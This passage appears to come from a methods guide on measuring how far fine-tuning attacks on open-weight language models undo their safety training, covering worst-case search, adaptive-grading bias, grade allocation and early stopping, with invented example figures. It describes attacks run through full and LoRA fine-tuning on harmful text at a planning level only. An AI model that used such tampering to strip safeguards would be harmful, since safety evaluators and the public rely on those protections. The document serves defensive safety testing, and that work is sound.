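If F(y) is the chance that one random run has a usable share of at most y, then F(y)^k is the chance that the best of k independent runs has a usable share of at most y. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) uses this relation to show how a model's best score improves as developers try more hyperparameter settings. The same relation can describe how an attacker's best result improves with more runs.

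The table gives the median best result if usable shares are normally distributed with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last column is for the case where one run in 500 instead belongs to a separate group that reaches 80%.

| Runs | Median best share, normal case | Chance of including a run from the rare group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46% | 8% |
| 240 | 53% | 38% |
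| 2,400 | 59% | 99% |

In the normal case, ten times as many runs add only six points to the team's result. If there is a rare group, there is a 62% chance that the team's 240 runs would contain no sign of it, but an attacker with ten times the budget would almost certainly find it. The curve also covers only the kind of run the team made, because longer training or better data would change F.

### Whether to extrapolate beyond the tested runs

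Extreme-value theory describes the highest values in large samples, and it can sometimes predict maxima beyond the data. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to prompts. They measured the probability p that each prompt produces a harmful output and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, their forecast assumes a straight line in the tail:

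log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

They estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended the line to larger n. Using tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful when a probability might be one in a thousand or one in a billion, but it is too imprecise for a usable share, because a forecast of 50% could mean anything from 5% to 100%. In a smaller test closer to our problem, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. Their average error in the highest probability was 0.172. An error that large in a usable share would change recovery by 0.43 in the running example.

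Tampering data would suit the method less well. Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues used probabilities calculated directly from the model, while our team has only a few expert grades per checkpoint. Fitting a line to the ten highest estimates would treat their inflation as part of the tail. With 24 identical checkpoints, the fit would predict that more runs would find worse ones, although none exist. Each attack type has only 40 runs, so the ten highest are a quarter of the sample, which is too large a share to treat as a tail. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, don't model attackers who adapt, and give no uncertainty estimates.

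Methods designed for hyperparameter searches might suit the problem better. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) used 48 runs to estimate how the best score would improve with further search. Confidence bands that assumed no shape for the scores became uninformative after eight runs, while bands based on a specific model of the scores extended beyond all 48. The longer bands depend on that model being accurate near the best settings, and it could be inaccurate if a defence fails suddenly at one setting.

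The team can extrapolate the worst case to decide whether more runs are worth the money, but it should not report the extrapolated figure. The extrapolation should use judge scores because they cover 100 answers per checkpoint. A basic check is to fit the curve to half the runs of each attack type and see whether it predicts the highest score in the full set. If the highest score is still rising steeply as runs are added, the team should do more runs, preferably with a skilled person choosing some of the settings.

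### A model reporting statement

O'Brien and colleagues found that one earlier study described its fine-tuning attacks as extensive but gave no numbers of examples or steps, which ruled out a proper comparison. The TamperBench software of Hossain and colleagues returns the best configuration from however many trials the user requests (50 in one example), so even two results from the same program may reflect very different amounts of searching. For the running example, with invented results, a statement with the necessary details could read:

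> The testers attacked the released weights with full fine-tuning and LoRA, each on harmful text, harmless text and a mixture of the two. They ran each of these six attack types 40 times, with random settings from ranges fixed in advance, and tested the final checkpoint of each run. The longest run took 40 processor-hours. A judge model scored 100 answers from each of the 240 checkpoints. The testers shortlisted the three highest-scoring checkpoints of each type and one more of each type chosen at random. Experts graded 240 answers from these 24 checkpoints in four rounds. The testers chose the checkpoint with the highest usable share in the final round, 18 out of 32, which came from LoRA on harmful text. Experts then graded 60 new answers from this checkpoint and accepted 27. These 60 grades alone give a usable share of 45% (95% interval 32% to 58%) and a recovery of 1.0 (0.69 to 1.31),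 treating the baseline shares of 5% and 45% as exact. Recovery may be higher for another tested checkpoint, or for attackers with other methods, longer runs or more skill.

The search result of 18 out of 32, or 56%, belongs in the statement so that readers can see how much the estimate fell on confirmation. Readers can also use the number of runs to judge how much work it would take to reproduce the result. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* cautions that a full search may overstate the success of a single attack, although ten settings chosen on a validation split recovered 85% of the full search's success rate on average.

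If the confirmed share is unexpectedly low, the team can reasonably test the runner-up as well. This takes another 60 grades, and the statement should give both results. If the team kept confirming new checkpoints and reported only the highest share, it would again be selecting for estimates that are high by chance.

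## Combining both aims in one grading plan

A team that wants to report both average recovery and the worst case has to divide its 600 grades between the two. The tampering studies described so far relied mainly on automatic grading, so they provide no precedent for this split, and the team has to calculate it.

### Why one sample cannot serve both aims

Suppose the team draws 240 of the 24,000 answers at random. Each answer has a 1% chance of selection, so a checkpoint with 100 answers has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting no grades. Only about 8% of checkpoints will get three or more. If a single checkpoint has a usable share of 60%, there is a 55% chance that the experts will accept none of its answers. One accepted answer would hardly stand out among the 32 or so they will accept in total.

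A search finds strong checkpoints much more reliably, but its grades greatly overstate average recovery. Suppose again that the shortlist has one checkpoint at 60% and 23 at 30%, and that the search uses 240 grades in four rounds. The experts will accept about a third of the answers they read. Using that rate as an estimate for all 24,000 answers would give an average recovery of about 0.7, when the true figure is 0.21. Pooling the search grades with 240 random ones and taking a plain mean would still give about 0.46.

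### How adaptive grading biases a mean

Adaptive grading also distorts the results for single checkpoints. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo give a formula for the bias when earlier results affect the number of grades:

bias = −Cov(ȳ, n) / E[n]

Here ȳ is the checkpoint's observed usable share and n is the number of grades it receives. If good early results lead to more grades, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Suppose a checkpoint has a true usable share of 30%. Experts grade two of its answers, then grade four more only if they accepted at least one. The observed share will average 20%, because 49% of the time experts reject both answers and stop grading.

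Picking the checkpoint with the highest result (the winner's curse) and stopping when the results look good also push the estimate up. If experts graded the same checkpoint only until they accepted an answer, its observed share of accepted answers would average 52%. Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias can be upward or downward when a study combines all three, so no fixed adjustment will correct it.

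The team can correct for oversampling the shortlist by recording selection probabilities, provided every answer had some chance of selection. Suppose the team grades 240 of the shortlist's 2,400 answers and 240 of the other 21,600, choosing at random within each group. Each shortlisted answer has a 10% chance of selection, so each one graded represents 10 answers. Each of the others has a 1.1% chance, so each one graded represents 90. If experts accept 75 answers from the shortlist and 27 from the rest, the estimated acceptance rate is (75 × 10 + 27 × 90) / 24,000, or about 13%, compared with 21% for the unweighted mean of the 480 grades.

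The later rounds of a halving search don't fit this scheme. Once the team drops a checkpoint, its remaining answers have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that. The method in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) starts with equal samples from every option, then varies the probabilities but keeps them all above zero. The team could do the same by giving each checkpoint it would otherwise drop a 10% chance of staying in. Each grade from a checkpoint kept by chance would then count ten times, which makes the estimate very unstable. *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* (2021) points out that subtracting a running average before weighting reduces this variance but still leaves it high.

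The search's first round is an exception because every shortlisted checkpoint gets four grades, which makes these 96 grades a fair sample of the shortlist. The team could treat the shortlist as a separate stratum and add these grades to the random sample. This would improve precision only slightly, because the shortlist contains only a tenth of all answers. If a third of its answers fell in each score stratum, the standard error of the average usable share would drop from 1.8 to about 1.7 points. The calculation also assumes that no expert grades influenced the shortlist. Keeping the two samples apart is simpler and loses little precision.

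### One plan for 600 grades

A balanced plan could look like this:

| Purpose | Grades | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Average recovery and judge check | 240 | 168 low-scoring, 48 middle and 24 high-scoring answers |
| Search for the worst case | 240 | Four rounds, starting with 24 checkpoints |
| Confirmation | 120 | 60 new answers from each of two finalists |

Within each attack type, the random sample uses proportional quotas of 28 low-scoring, 8 middle-scoring and 4 high-scoring answers, assuming the types have similar mixes of scores. Compared with using all 600 grades to estimate the average, this raises the standard error of the usable share from 1.2 to 1.8 points and that of recovery from 0.029 to 0.046. The 95% interval for average recovery is wide, at about 0.12 to 0.30, but would still distinguish this model from one where the average attack closes half the gap.

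A second finalist is useful when the top two checkpoints are close. If their true shares are 60% and 50%, the weaker one will rank first after 32 search grades on each about one time in five. The team should report both confirmed results, since the higher one alone would again be inflated.

Two other splits show what the team gives up on each side:

| Split (random, search, confirmation) | Standard error of average recovery | Chance that the search finds the strongest shortlisted checkpoint |
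|---|---|---|
| 420, 120, 60 | 0.034 | about 50% |
| 240, 240, 120 | 0.046 | about 75% |
| 120, 360, 120 | 0.064 | about 85% |

The chances assume one checkpoint at 60% and 23 at 30%, with the same four rounds scaled up or down. Moving from the first split to the second raises the search's chance of success by 25 percentage points, but another 120 search grades add only about ten more. The balanced plan is therefore a reasonable default for a team that needs both figures.

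A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to choose the third split, since missing a checkpoint could do far more damage than estimating the average imprecisely. Researchers comparing two published defences would be better off with the first split.

The best division of grades depends as much on the quality of the judge as on the stakes. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the experts' grades, the standard error of the usable share under the balanced plan would rise only from 1.8 to 2.2 points. But a shortlist of 24 would include the strongest checkpoint just 10% of the time, so the search's overall chance of success would fall from about 75% to under 8%. A team that distrusts its judge should put more grades into the random sample and fix the screening before it runs a long search. A very good judge allows a shorter shortlist, which makes each search grade more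 useful.

With more attack types, both halves of the plan have fewer grades for each type. With 12 types, a random sample of 240 gives each type 20 grades, and the standard error of each type's mean recovery is about 0.16, compared with 0.11 for six types. Four shortlist places per type would make 48 checkpoints, and a first round of four grades each would use 192 of the 240 search grades. The first split is better for a team that has to report a mean for each of many types. A team that mainly wants to find the worst case can cut the shortlist to two places per type, but it is then more likely to miss a checkpoint that the judge underrates. The third split suits a test with only two or three types.

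### What theory adds about the trade-off

Statisticians study the same conflict in experiments that compare several treatments or products. They call an experimental design Pareto optimal if no other design does at least as well on both aims and better on one. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) defines Pareto optimality in terms of the accuracy of estimates and regret, which is the loss from assigning people to inferior options during the experiment. The definition helps rule out wasteful grading plans. A simple random sample of 240 answers has a standard error of 2.2 points, while the stratified sample has one of 1.8 points with the same number of grades. Stratifying also leaves the search unchanged, so a team with a working judge has no reason to choose the simple random sample.

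Several plans can be Pareto optimal, and choosing among them requires a common scale. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, propose one for experiments that pick a winner and then estimate its effect. For two treatments whose true effects differ by Δ:

total squared error = Δ² × (chance of picking the wrong one) + variance of the winner's estimate

The formula requires an estimate that is unbiased after the choice, which a confirmation sample provides. Xu and colleagues found that the formula's two terms favour different allocations. Picking the better option requires fairly even samples, while estimating it precisely requires more samples from that option.

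The team can also use the formula to divide its grades between search and confirmation. With the balanced plan, the search misses the strongest checkpoint about 25% of the time, and a miss understates the worst case by 0.3 in usable share. The first term is therefore 0.3² × 0.25, or 0.0225. The variance with 60 confirmation grades is only 0.004, so extra search grades would reduce the total error much more than extra confirmation grades. If the strongest checkpoint led by only 0.05, the first term could never exceed 0.0025, and the money would be better spent on confirmation. The team won't know the gap in advance but should have a rough idea of it after two or three rounds.

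A search can work well even with poor estimates. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) studies how to choose a fixed number of groups to treat so that the total benefit is close to the maximum. Estimating every group's effect to within ε takes a number of samples that grows with 1/ε². For reasonably smooth distributions of effects, choosing a set whose total benefit is within a fraction ε of the best possible takes a number that grows only with 1/ε, because swapping two groups near the cutoff barely changes the total. This is a good reason to drop checkpoints on rough evidence, but it gives less assurance that the search will catch a single dangerous outlier, since the total benefit of a large set hardly depends on any one member.

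Lin and colleagues also study regret and accuracy together. In their model, the best fixed allocation gives most samples to the leading option and gives each of the others a share proportional to N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of samples. Increasing N eightfold would halve that share. However, regret has no direct equivalent in a tampering test, because grading a weak checkpoint only uses up a grade and doesn't cause harm the way assigning a patient to a worse treatment does.

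Another of their results bears on the random sample. A team might hope to improve it by running a pilot and then moving grades to the attack types whose verdicts vary most. Lin and colleagues derive an exact condition for when such a two-stage design beats equal samples, assuming normally distributed results. The possible gain depends on how much the standard deviations σ_i differ among the K options:

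largest possible reduction = 1 − (Σσ_i)² / (K × Σσ_i²)

If 10% of answers are usable for three attack types and 20% for the other three, unequal allocation can reduce the squared error by at most 2% compared with equal allocation, and the pilot would need about 380 grades to meet the break-even condition. If the shares are 2% and 25%, the maximum reduction is 21%, and a pilot of 60 grades appears to be enough. But yes-or-no grades are far from normally distributed, and ten pilot grades would often include no usable answers from an attack type with a 2% share. Grading equal numbers per attack type is safer for a budget of this size.

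### The order of work

The team should write the plan before anyone grades an answer. It needs to state:

- the attack types and their weights in the average;
- the strata, quotas and method of random selection;
- the shortlist rule, and what result of the judge check would change it;
- the size of each search round and the rule for ties;
- the number of finalists and confirmation grades;
- any rule for stopping early.

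The experts then grade the random sample. Grading it first keeps the average independent of the search and gives the experts practice on a typical mix of answers before they grade the strongest ones. At 15 minutes per answer, 240 grades take six experts ten hours each.

The same grades also check the judge, so the team doesn't need a separate 60 for that. With 40 grades per attack type, the standard error of a type's usable share is at most eight percentage points, small enough to reveal an error of 0.2 or more in the judge's scores. The team should also compare acceptance rates across the strata. If experts accept about 14 of the 24 high-scoring answers and 14 of the 48 middle ones, the judge is separating good answers from mediocre ones. If the rates are similar, the judge is a weak guide to the top checkpoints, and the team should fill more of the shortlist at random or try another judge.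 Because the quotas were fixed beforehand, these grades can still count towards the average.

The team then runs the search rounds, followed by confirmation with new answers. It should record every draw as it happens, including each answer's selection probability, because it can't reliably reconstruct those probabilities once the results have influenced later choices.

The balanced plan leaves nothing for surprises. Cutting each of its three parts by 15% frees 90 grades:

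| Purpose | Grades |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 204 |
| Search (96 in the first round, then three rounds of 36) | 204 |
| Confirmation (51 for each finalist) | 102 |
| Repeated anchor answers | 40 |
| An attack type added late | 50 |

The standard error of the average usable share rises only from 1.8 to 2.0 points. If someone publishes a new attack halfway through the test, the team can make 40 runs and use 34 grades on a random sample, the same number as for every other type. The remaining 16 provide four grades for each of four new shortlisted checkpoints, which the team can then compare with those that survived the first round. The written plan should specify how the weights will change, for example from one sixth to one seventh. If no new attack appears, the team can use the spare grades for confirmation.

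### Running the grading rounds

The team should hide the attack and checkpoint behind each answer from the graders, along with its judge score and round. An expert who knows that an answer comes from a finalist may read it more generously, or look harder for mistakes. The last rounds are the hardest to disguise because all their answers come from a few strong checkpoints. Mixing in anchor answers helps, and so does sending the confirmation sample in the same format as earlier batches. Graders may still recognise a checkpoint's style, but the team should not edit the answers to remove it.

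An anchor is an answer that experts grade again in later rounds to show whether their standards have changed. Such a change would be easy to mistake for a difference between checkpoints. If the panel became five points stricter between the random sample and confirmation, the confirmed recovery would be 0.125 too low. Statistical reweighting may not correct this. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) uses a simulation with steadily rising outcomes to show how a method designed for stable conditions can become biased.

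With 40 grades, the team can repeat eight anchors in each of the four search rounds and again at confirmation. Several should be borderline, since a small change in strictness will affect them first. Some should come from the safeguarded and reference models, because recovery also depends on their earlier grades. If experts normally reverse 10% of their verdicts, they would reverse three or more of the eight anchors by chance about 4% of the time. If they reverse that many, the team should discuss the grading guide with the panel before continuing. Eight anchors will miss a small drift, but all 40 repeats together are more likely to reveal it.

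Experts may also remember an anchor and repeat their old verdict. Giving the anchor to a different expert avoids this, but then a changed verdict could reflect the new grader's standards. Using both approaches is probably best, with at least a few days between readings by the same person.

Late grades are a problem mainly in the search. Ao and colleagues prove that delays leave the cost of their search unchanged and postpone its decision by no more than the longest delay. A team using simple halving, though, can misrank checkpoints if it relies on incomplete results, because long, detailed answers take longest to grade and may be the most likely to work. Suppose a checkpoint has eight answers in a round, and experts have accepted two of the six they have returned. Its final count of accepted answers could be anywhere from two to four. The team can drop it before the last two grades arrive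 only if even four would be too low for the next round.

Grading also creates a security problem, because it turns 24,000 answers of unknown quality, most of them useless, into a list of the ones experts consider correct. That list is far more valuable to someone with harmful intent. The team should store verdicts under random codes, separately from the answers, and give the key linking the two to someone who does not grade. Experts should see only their own batches, on machines that the team controls. The finalists' weights need at least as much protection, since they can be used to produce new answers.

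### Stopping early

Ordinary 95% intervals don't account for a team checking its results as they arrive and stopping once an interval looks decisive. With five equally spaced checks of normally distributed data, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value is about 14%, not the intended 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the team checks.

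The team can build such a guarantee by treating the evidence as a bet on whether a finalist's usable share is above the danger threshold of 25%. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.8 for every accepted answer and by 0.733 for every rejected one. The expected multiplier is 1 if the true share is exactly 25% (0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.733) and below 1 if the share is lower. In either case, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop and call the checkpoint dangerous as soon as it does. For example, the stake is about 23 after eight accepted answers and five rejected ones.

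A checkpoint at 60% would reach that point after about 15 grades on average, and one at 45% after about 35. Stopping there would leave many of the 60 confirmation grades for the other finalist. But the share observed when grading stops early is too high on average, for the reason Shin and colleagues give, so the team could claim only that the checkpoint is above the threshold. To report a recovery figure, the team should finish the planned sample.

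*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same betting idea to estimating an average. Language models judge every item in a stream, and people label some of the items. At first, every item has the same chance of being labeled. Once at least 30 human labels are available, a statistical model uses the judges' outputs to predict how much human verdicts vary for each kind of item. Items with more predicted variation get a higher chance of being labeled, but every item keeps a minimum chance (5% in most tests). The estimate weights each human label by the inverse of the item's chance of being labeled.

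Gao and colleagues aimed to label between 5% and 20% of the items in their tests. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. On news headlines, it needed 616 instead of 742. Across the experiments, they report needing roughly 10% to 25% fewer human labels.

The savings came partly from how items were chosen and partly from how labels were combined with judge scores. In simulations, the learned selection rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than equal selection probabilities to reach an interval six points wide. Choosing items on which the judges were uncertain did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing those on which they disagreed did markedly worse. This suggests that the team should be wary of sending experts mainly the answers on which two judges disagree. In a separate comparison,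 where all items had equal selection probabilities, the study's way of combining labels with judge scores needed 36.4% fewer labels than a standard prediction-powered method to reach an interval seven points wide.

Gao and colleagues also simulated all the judges failing together, by reversing the relationship between the judges' scores and a hidden factor behind the human verdicts on the same 8% or so of items. The intervals still contained the true average at least 95% of the time, and the method still needed the fewest labels. The theory predicts this, because the guarantee depends on selecting items for labelling at random, not on accurate judges.

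The same failure could make a search for the worst checkpoint miss it. Eight percent of the team's answers is 1,920, enough to include every answer from 19 checkpoints. If the judges underrated all 19, the random sample would still give a sound estimate of the average, but the most dangerous checkpoint might not reach the shortlist.

The team's budget is also much tighter than any in the study. A random sample of 240 covers 1% of the answers, so the minimum probability would have to be below 1%. At 0.5%, one accepted answer would represent 200. The method also assumes that the population of items stays the same, which is no longer true once a new attack type is added. It assumes that human labels contain no errors as well, which is not true if graders are inconsistent.

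Keeping the option to stop grading at any time makes the interval wider. In the main simulation, with about 2,000 labels, the method's average interval was 5.4 points wide if the researchers could stop whenever they liked and 3.4 points wide if they fixed the stopping point in advance. If the same ratio held for the team's 240 random grades, the margin around the usable share would grow from 3.6 to 5.7 points. The wider margin isn't worth accepting if the team intends to use the whole sample anyway. The option makes more sense when the team can stop as soon as the answer is clear. For example, if it only wants to know whether average recovery is below 0.5, and the true value is 0.21, roughly 60 grades might be enough.
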